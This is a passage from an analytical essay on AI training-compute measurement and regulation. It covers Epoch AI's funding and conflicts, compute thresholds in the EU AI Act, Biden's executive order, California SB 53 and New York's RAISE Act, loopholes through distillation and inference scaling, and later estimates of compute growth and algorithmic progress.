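Epoch AI is independent of the laboratories, none of which owns it, but it relies heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those with published amounts total about $50 million, of which about 96 percent came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. One grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 made up nearly half the total. Coefficient Giving does not sell AI models, so it has no obvious reason to want a particular growth rate. But it has views about which questions matter, and a group with one main funder will find them difficult to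 ignore.

AI companies are among Epoch AI's paying clients. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the group's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in 2024 and 2025, and commissioned an audit of the benchmark's data in 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI have had models evaluated, and Anthropic had a small pilot for a new benchmark. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. The group says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes, charges at least what consultants would, and discloses research sponsorship and data agreements with industry.

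FrontierMath is the most awkward of these arrangements because OpenAI, which advertises its models partly by their benchmark scores, paid for the test. The funding page doesn't give the price or describe what access OpenAI had to the problems, and a company that has seen the questions can prepare for them. Estimates of training compute raise less of a conflict, because Epoch AI can publish its reasoning for each one and anyone can redo the calculation. Publishing the questions of a secret test would ruin it, so readers have to trust whoever keeps them.

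Epoch AI concedes that some of its work may speed up AI, including its research on scaling laws and the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI researchers who measured AI progress faced the same problem in 2020. Moving the work to a non-profit changed who had a financial stake in the results, but companies can use good measurements regardless of who publishes them.

### Figures that only the laboratories can produce

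The laboratories continued to make the measurements that require access to their own staff and systems, and by 2026 they were also publishing a new kind, on how much AI research is done by AI. The main examples are Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research tasks on which Claude does most of the work, and OpenAI's figure for the work its researchers delegate to agents. For a government that wants early warning, these may matter more than training compute, since AI that speeds up AI research could make progress faster than every older trend predicts.

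Outsiders have almost no way to check these figures. To reproduce Anthropic's percentage, they would need a list of the research tasks, a rule for deciding what counts as one task, and records of what Claude and the staff each contributed. The result could change a great deal depending on the rule. If Claude did most of the work on 80 small tasks and people did 20 large ones, Claude's share would be 80 percent by number of tasks, but only a third by working time if each large task took eight times as long. Small classification errors cannot explain a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, but the rise could partly reflect staff giving Claude many minor jobs they had previously not bothered to do.

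It is unclear whether a laboratory would rather overstate or understate its figure. A high figure impresses investors and supports the argument that AI is advancing quickly, but it may also bring regulation. The inputs to OpenAI's 2018 count were mostly public, but those for the 2026 figures exist only inside the companies. An auditor could test Anthropic's percentage against a random sample of task records without making the research public. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had suggested that auditors could use a laboratory's compute accounts in the same way.

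## 2023–2026: Training compute becomes a legal threshold

While developers were publishing less about their models, governments began to demand one of the omitted figures, training compute. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Within two years the European Union and California had also set *compute thresholds*, amounts of training compute above which a developer has legal obligations.

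This table places two OpenAI models among the main thresholds:

| | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 1,160 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3,650 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 116,000 |
| GPT-4 (2023, Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 243,000 |
| American threshold | 10^26 | 1.16 million |

Training GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of the compute that triggers the stricter European duties. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's total, but Epoch AI's estimate is more than twice the European threshold and just over a fifth of the American one.

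### An example figure in a 2023 paper

Three months before Biden's order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested 10^26 FLOP as a possible threshold. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted governments to set safety standards for the most capable general-purpose models, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

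They worried about abilities such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, but nobody could tell before training whether a model would have them. Because the rules would cover development as well as release, a company needed to know in advance whether they applied to it. Training compute can settle this in advance because developers plan it carefully before a large run. Anderljung and colleagues also estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more, so anyone who could pay for the run could probably afford to comply.

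They offered the figure only as an example and made no definite recommendation. Their appendix on scaling laws, where they warn that loss is an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks, helps explain this caution. As an alternative, they considered regulating only models likely to outperform those already shown to be safe. But a new algorithm or better data could make a model dangerous even if it seemed weaker than those models, and a regulator would need sensitive information to detect this.

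### Orders, bills and statutes

These are the main American and European measures that use a compute threshold:

| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
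| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown capability, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
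| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and, after amendment, $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed, and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from AI developers but did not require developers to seek approval before training a model. It counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a company could not avoid reporting by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The compute threshold for biological models was a thousandth of the general one, and the order did not explain how either threshold was chosen.

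Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 each. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. At the one-third utilisation that OpenAI assumed in 2018, it would take about five weeks.

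All these figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. It proposed permanent rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. A developer can know this before training starts, since compute is allocated in advance.

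A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark scores or forecasts from scaling laws. It cannot avoid classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold the same way if the model's abilities or influence are great enough.

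The AI Act's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations and order changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one group of questions about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers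 of some of the most advanced models.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only large and expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but imposed much lighter duties. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

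Under SB 53, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model, but only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

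### The lower European threshold

Under the AI Act, developers of ordinary general-purpose models also have lighter duties, such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training material. The Act defines these models by the range of tasks they can do, which is hard for a developer to check. The Commission therefore set a rough guideline of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video.

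The compute threshold is only a guideline. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would exceed it but would not count as general-purpose if it could only transcribe speech. The same is true of a program that only plays chess. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP by Carey's figure, so it would have exceeded the threshold but still fallen outside the rules.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. It raised this to 10^23 after a consultation, explaining that its smaller examples had been research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the law should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the higher threshold and another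 126 that might reach it.

The Commission justified 10^23 as the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters, a size mentioned in the AI Act's preamble. But the compute needed for a model of that size depends enormously on how long the developer trains it. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the total would be:

6 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/800 of the guideline. A billion-parameter model has to train on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. The guideline thus reflects how companies trained small models in 2025 and could become a poor guide if they start training them differently.

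### Counting compute for a regulator

In an annex, the Commission explains two ways to estimate training compute. They are the methods that Amodei and Hernandez used in 2018, although the Commission's developers work with their own records:

| | OpenAI, 2018 | European Commission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From the design | Operations per example × examples × passes, with a factor of 3 for training | Operations per training pass × passes, or 6 × parameters × tokens for many language models |
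| From the hardware | Chips × speed × time × utilisation | The same |
| Utilisation | Usually assumed to be a third for GPUs | The developer's own figure (50 percent in the examples) |
| Numerical precision | All operations count equally | All operations count equally |
| Accuracy | Within a factor of two to three | Within 30 percent |

The tighter margin is reasonable because a developer knows how many chips it used and for how long. But a developer could estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, when it actually used 1.17 × 10^25, above it, and still be within the margin. The Commission also asks for the figure to two significant digits, which is more precision than a 30 percent margin can support. Its worked examples apply only one method to each model, so they don't check one method against another, as OpenAI did for AlexNet and four other systems.

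Deciding which computation counts is harder than doing the arithmetic. The AI Act refers to *cumulative* compute, which includes fine-tuning and other work meant to improve a model before release. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's abilities, with some exceptions:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later updates to the parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
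| Generating private training data, including examples the developer discards | Generating data that is publicly available |
| Training the models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger model from which the new one learns |
| | Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the developer how to train better |

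If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model may make many attempts at each problem. The last exception, for trials that teach only the developer's staff, is harder to apply when a program also learns from the trials. In Google's Neural Architecture Search, a program learned from thousands of trial networks, so a company using such a method could not easily claim the exception.

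The guidelines settle some of the questions that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* raised in 2020, including how to treat 8-bit operations and earlier training. They do not bind developers, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

### What came from the laboratories' measurements

Part of the route from measurement to law is well documented. The Commission's guidelines cite Kaplan and colleagues for the 6ND formula, though they give no source for the hardware method. The Commission's research centre also recruited outside experts, whose technical advice the Commission took into account when it wrote the guidelines. Their work included the report *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla. The experts began only in September 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act,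 so they could influence how developers count compute but not the original choice of 10^25.

Erben and colleagues also drew on informal conversations with employees of AI companies, because most developers had published little about how they trained their reasoning models. The companies therefore influenced the report's advice on counting compute even when they released no figures. The report does not identify the employees or their employers.

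The 2023 paper also has close ties to the laboratories' measurements. Its six main authors included Whittlestone and two people who worked at OpenAI, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe. Anderljung and colleagues thanked Clark, Heim and Sastry for comments. They cited Hernandez and Brown's efficiency study for the main weakness of a fixed threshold, which is that the same compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve.

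No such evidence links that paper to Biden's order. The matching figure and the short interval make some influence plausible, and officials could easily have read a paper by so many prominent specialists. But 10^26 is also a round number just above the compute used to train the largest models of 2023, so officials might have chosen it themselves. Brockman and Clark had presented OpenAI's compute figures to House committees in 2018 and 2019, but this doesn't show that the officials who drafted the order used them.

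The order's influence on California's legislation is easier to see. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which repeats the order's phrase almost word for word. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, but neither position is evidence of where the threshold came from.

The European figure has no documented origin in a laboratory's work. GPT-4 was the leading model when negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about twice that many. The negotiators may well have wanted a threshold that GPT-4 would cross.

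### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the best-developed defence of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve closer attention. Crossing the threshold might oblige a developer to notify the government and test the model. The test results would then help determine what precautions the model needs, since compute alone should not decide this.

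A good filter has to work early and cheaply. Erben and colleagues give four reasons why compute does so:

- More compute generally means greater ability, as the scaling laws suggest.
- A developer can estimate it before training and knows it before release.
- Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check it without seeing the model.
- It rises with cost, so the rules fall mainly on developers with large budgets.

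Heim and Koessler consider alternatives such as parameter counts, the amount of data, capability tests and risk estimates. Parameter counts can mislead, since Chinchilla outperformed the much larger Gopher. Capability tests are closer to what a regulator cares about, but most require a finished model, and a developer needs to know before then whether it must run them.

Compute also has advantages beyond prediction. Sastry and colleagues consider it a good target for regulation when governments have reason to regulate the inputs to AI, although they warn that compute rules can centralise control over an important technology. A reporting duty can partly reverse the secrecy that began with GPT-4. A developer whose model crosses the European threshold must tell the Commission how much compute it used, even if it doesn't publish the figure.

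This is a convincing case for a duty to notify. It is weaker for more burdensome duties, because they also fall on developers whose models cross the threshold by accident. The European arrangement handles this fairly well on paper, since developers can contest their classification and the Commission can add models that the threshold misses. Whether it works depends on how quickly officials can make those decisions.

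### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She had been one of 24 listed authors on the 2023 paper, which stated that they did not necessarily endorse all of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

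Inferring risk from compute requires two uncertain steps, predicting ability from compute and predicting harm from ability. The scaling laws support only part of the first step, since they relate compute to loss. The link between loss and ability can be weak. For example, the smaller PaLM model beat chance where GPT-3 had failed to, even though it used slightly less training compute.

The second step depends on what people use a model for and how well others can defend themselves. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. Biden's order addressed this with a separate threshold for models trained on biological data, but a government can set such a threshold only for a danger it has already identified.

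Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is an imperfect proxy, so much of the disagreement concerns what happens when it fails. Their argument requires only that compute identifies the right models more often than any other early measure. Hooker's objection is most serious when a law covers only models above a compute threshold, because a dangerous model just below it is then not covered at all. That was true of SB 1047 and is broadly true of SB 53, whereas the European Commission can also designate models below its threshold. Hooker's evidence that small models can perform well is therefore a good reason to add other criteria, but it does not show that regulators would do better without a compute threshold.

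### Should a threshold rise or fall?

Better algorithms create a problem that no single adjustment can solve, because people want thresholds for two different purposes.

Suppose the EU had meant its threshold to catch any model as able as a 10^25 FLOP model of December 2023. Better algorithms would let later developers build such a model with less compute. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time gives the saving over the three years to December 2026, and Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months gives a larger one:

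2^(36/16) = 4.8

2^(36/9) = 16

The threshold should then have fallen to between 6 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both rates come from image recognition, so these figures are only illustrative for language models.

Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. If the EU wanted to catch only the leading models, the threshold should have risen by the same factor, to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is at least 600 times the other answer.

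Anderljung and colleagues lean towards lowering the threshold. They suggest a formula that reduces it as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. The law would then stay aimed at a particular level of danger, but it would cover more and more developers. They also say that if society's defences improve, a once-dangerous ability might no longer need regulating.

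The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission says this does not mean a fixed level of ability, so a fixed compute threshold fits the definition badly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 81 will exceed 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so by then the current one could capture at least eight times as many as they recommend.

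The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so, but that it had not committed to a change. Tens of models were about to cross the existing threshold. Raising it would save officials from reviewing unremarkable models, but it would also release developers from safety duties for models as capable as those that prompted the law. If one of those models can help someone make a weapon, that risk remains even when newer models are more capable.

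Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute as an alternative measure. It is a possible compromise, because 10^25 FLOP used with better algorithms would count for more. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy required the company to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute rose fourfold. A company can estimate the gain from better algorithms by comparing its models with earlier ones, but a regulator would need that confidential information from every company. Erdil and Besiroglu's results suggest that the estimate would also depend on the level of performance chosen for the comparison.

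### Distillation and fine-tuning

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less compute, and the Commission does not count the larger model's training compute toward the small model's total.

Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula it used 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. Its developer has it write a trillion tokens of private training text and uses them to train a 50-billion-parameter model. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since the parameters do not change:

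Writing the text: 2 × 500 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP

Training the small model: 6 × 50 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The small model's total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold. Counting all of the larger model's training compute would cause the opposite distortion, because every small model derived from it would exceed the threshold, however weak.

New York's legislature tried a more targeted remedy in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. The bill applied to a model distilled from one above the main threshold if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million. This would have covered serious attempts to copy a leading model while exempting hobbyists. For the rule to work, though, the developer of the smaller model would still have had to know and admit which model it had copied.

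Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a company could change what a model does without noticeably increasing the total compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which very few fine-tuners will do. This spares thousands of small firms unsuitable paperwork, but the compute test will also rarely apply to someone who fine-tunes a model to be dangerous.

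A developer might also release a model just below the threshold and leave others to train it further. Anderljung and colleagues suggested some minimum requirements for openly released models with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold compute. Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for the result.

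### Compute spent after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs, for example by having it write out a long chain of reasoning or produce many answers and pick the best. Erben and colleagues list this among the reasons pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to ability. Reinforcement learning is another reason. The EU and California count the compute used for it, but not the compute used to answer users.

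*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling threatens the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds, because a user could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. The paper reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a contest for solving visual puzzles, showing that performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But someone who gave a model like GPT-4 100,000 times its usual compute might be unable to use most of it without considerable further research.

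Adding the compute used to run a model to its training total would not solve the problem. A model with 100 billion parameters might be trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and one that uses 10,000 times as much takes 2 × 10^18. That could greatly improve the answer, but it is still less than a millionth of the training compute. The compute for every answer the model ever gives would add up to a large number, but that number would measure the model's popularity. A threshold that included running compute would have to depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer cannot know in advance.

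*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping 10^26 FLOP of pre-training as the main threshold and adding a lower one to catch models that users could amplify in this way. The number of extra models might be manageable, since in the projections for 2028 a threshold of 10^25 catches about twice as many models as one of 10^26. But regulators would still have to test each of those models with as much running compute as a determined user could afford, because a model could pass a test that used little compute and still become dangerous with more.

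## How the measurements of 2018–2022 compare with what followed

The measurements of AI progress made between 2018 and 2022 have held up much better than the extrapolations from them. The researchers who made the measurements offered fewer forecasts than their charts might suggest. OpenAI described past growth in training compute and said that, with enough economic incentive, the trend could continue "for several more years". Brockman went further, telling Congress that OpenAI expected five more years of it. Readers, including critics of the trend, then extrapolated it to see where it would lead.

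### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 65 months later. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled about 19 times:

2^(65/3.4) = 570,000

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the trend had continued, a model in March 2023 would have used about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25, only 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

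This comparison depends heavily on the figure for AlphaGo Zero, which has become doubtful. Epoch AI once put it above 10^23 FLOP, but in its list of models since 2010 Epoch AI gives 6.5 × 10^20, about 250 times less than Carey. The reason for the change is unclear. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulated games that supplied its training data, so the lower figure may leave those games out. The table shows how much the choice matters, and adds a comparison that starts from Google's translation system:

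| Starting point | FLOP | Growth by GPT-4 | Growth at the 3.4-month rate | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Carey's figure | 1.6 × 10^23 | 130-fold | 570,000-fold | 9.2 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI's lower figure | 6.5 × 10^20 | 32,000-fold | 570,000-fold | 4.3 months |
| Google's translation system (September 2016) | 6.6 × 10^21 | 3,200-fold | 8 million-fold | 6.7 months |

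The extrapolation is too high in all three rows, by a factor of 18 in the second and more than 2,000 in the first and third.

The lower figure would also reduce OpenAI's best-known number, the growth in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold, with a doubling time of nearly six months. There is evidence of fast growth before 2017 even without AlphaGo Zero. Compute also doubled about every 3.5 months from AlexNet to Google's translation system, although the estimate for that system is uncertain too.

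### A slower rate that has lasted

In 2024 Epoch AI studied models that ranked among the ten largest when they were released. Their compute grew 6.9-fold a year up to mid-2020. Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth slowed at some point in the decade, most likely around 2018, and estimated the later rate at 4.2-fold a year. It excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and including them lowered the later rate to 3.3-fold.

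Epoch AI offered one explanation, without much confidence. In the early 2010s, experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to arrange.

The slower rate has since held up well. Epoch AI calculated that, starting from GPT-3, the largest model of March 2023 should have used 10^25 FLOP if compute grew fourfold a year, or 3 × 10^25 if it grew fivefold. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 lies between the two. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, applied to the same starting point, gives nearly 3 × 10^26, about 14 times the GPT-4 estimate.

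The latest figures are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. A month earlier, President Trump had rescinded the order that made this amount a reporting threshold. In July 2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP or so, also according to Epoch AI. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, developers would have reached that amount in early 2021, more than four years before Grok 4 came out. Larger runs may exist, since most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use.

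Longer training accounts for part of this growth. Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018. It also argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and that developers would reach this limit around 2027. They would then have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

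### Did cost end the trend?

Carey calculated in 2018 that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years before nobody could pay for it. It ended within that time, so he was right and Brockman was wrong. But developers slowed down long before they reached the $20 billion that Carey thought a company might spend on one experiment. Grok 4's training compute is about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. At the $450 that Lohn and Musser of CSET assumed for each one in 2022, it would have cost:

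5.8 million × $450 = $2.6 billion

Chips have become cheaper since then, so the true cost was probably lower. Cost may still have contributed to the slowdown, because companies have to justify each new cluster well before they run out of money. Carey had allowed for this by calling his dates upper limits.

Lohn and Musser predicted in 2022 that the trend would soon break, but it already had, as their own figure for GPT-3 suggested. At the price they used, GPT-4 would have cost about $110 million, compared with the $13 billion that the old trend implied for May 2023. The gap supports their argument, because they presented the $13 billion figure as a reason to doubt the trend.

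Neither analysis showed that compute growth would stop, and it has continued at a rate companies could afford for longer. Carey's ceiling now looks low, since OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, although that is not for a single model.

The same argument now applies to the slower trend. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.4-fold a year, or 2.6-fold when they used cloud rental prices. At 3.5-fold a year, the successor to a $1 billion training run today would cost $150 billion in four years.

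The supply of chips may be a nearer limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute in the largest runs. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of new capacity would double every year. Epoch AI writes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, which was OpenAI's 2018 figure for the whole world's hardware budget. Speeding up chip production further would, according to Epoch AI, require dramatic economic changes.

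### Later estimates of algorithmic progress

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time came from image recognition. Most later work concerns language models, and nearly all of it finds faster progress.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann's formula for loss and assumed that better algorithms make each parameter (N) and each training token (D) go further every year:

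effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Ho and colleagues fitted a and b to the published losses. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. Overall, they estimated that the required compute halved about every 8 months, but the 90 percent range of 2 to 22 months includes Hernandez and Brown's figure.

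Small differences in halving time lead to very different totals. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their estimate to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, whereas a 16-month halving time would give about 110-fold. They noted that their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

In late 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a general capability score C, which they calculated from 38 benchmarks by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. For models trained by the same recipe, they assumed:

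C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models:

e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9

On this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. But the answer is fourfold if k comes from Llama 2 alone and about twentyfold if it comes from Llama 3.1, and the full range extends from no improvement to 50-fold. A lower k means that extra compute did less, so the calculation gives algorithms more of the credit. (Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors.)

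The main estimates, converted to halving times, are:

| Study | Subject | Required compute halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Images, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Images | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language, 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 2–22) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks | 5 months (range from 2 months to never) |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Language, 2012–2023, at the scale of notable models | 11 months |

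### Gains that appear only at large scale

The last of these estimates comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment, training small language models with and without the period's main innovations, such as better ways of adjusting parameters and of encoding the order of words. Most of these reduced the compute needed by less than half. All the changes together, including the move to transformers, reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total stayed below 100-fold.

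They found most of the missing gain in the replacement of the LSTM, an older network design for language, by the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Suppose that, after subtracting the loss no model can avoid, an old method's loss falls as C^(−0.08) and a new one's as C^(−0.10). The saving from switching is then proportional to:

C^(1 − 0.08/0.10) = C^0.2

With these invented exponents, the saving grows tenfold whenever compute grows 100,000-fold, even if nobody invents anything further. Gundlach and colleagues extended their own curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023:

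| Change | Saving |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule for model size | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Other innovations | 2.6-fold |
| All together | About 3,360-fold |

This explains much of the disagreement, because a study of large models should find bigger gains than a study of small ones. It also means that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. The latest transformers in their analysis seem to improve by 63 percent a year over the LSTM as developers scale them up, but they have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer and so show no progress against it.

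The 352-fold figure is still an extrapolation over a huge range. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for it had 29 million parameters, and the result depends heavily on a small difference between two fitted exponents. They also acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to how economists measure productivity, which is to attribute to technology whatever growth other inputs don't explain. It treats the bias towards large scale as proven, which seems too strong given how small the experiments were. But it is right that if new algorithms need large amounts of compute to be useful, AI that automated their invention could not produce unlimited advances until developers had also built the computers. The paper adds that researchers with fixed compute might instead find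 better ways to use small runs, as some academics already do.

Hernandez and Brown's claim that algorithms improved faster than hardware also depends on scale. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over a decade might be only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. Hernandez and Brown suspected that their ImageNet figure was too low for the most advanced systems, and later work on language models mostly supports that suspicion.

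Multiplying the growth in compute by the gain from algorithms also requires care. Fivefold growth in compute and a two- to sixfold gain from algorithms would together raise effective compute 10- to 30-fold a year, roughly matching or exceeding the growth of raw compute in OpenAI's original trend. But if much of the algorithmic gain occurs only because compute is growing, the two factors are not independent, and a slowdown in one would slow the other.

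### Universities and the largest models

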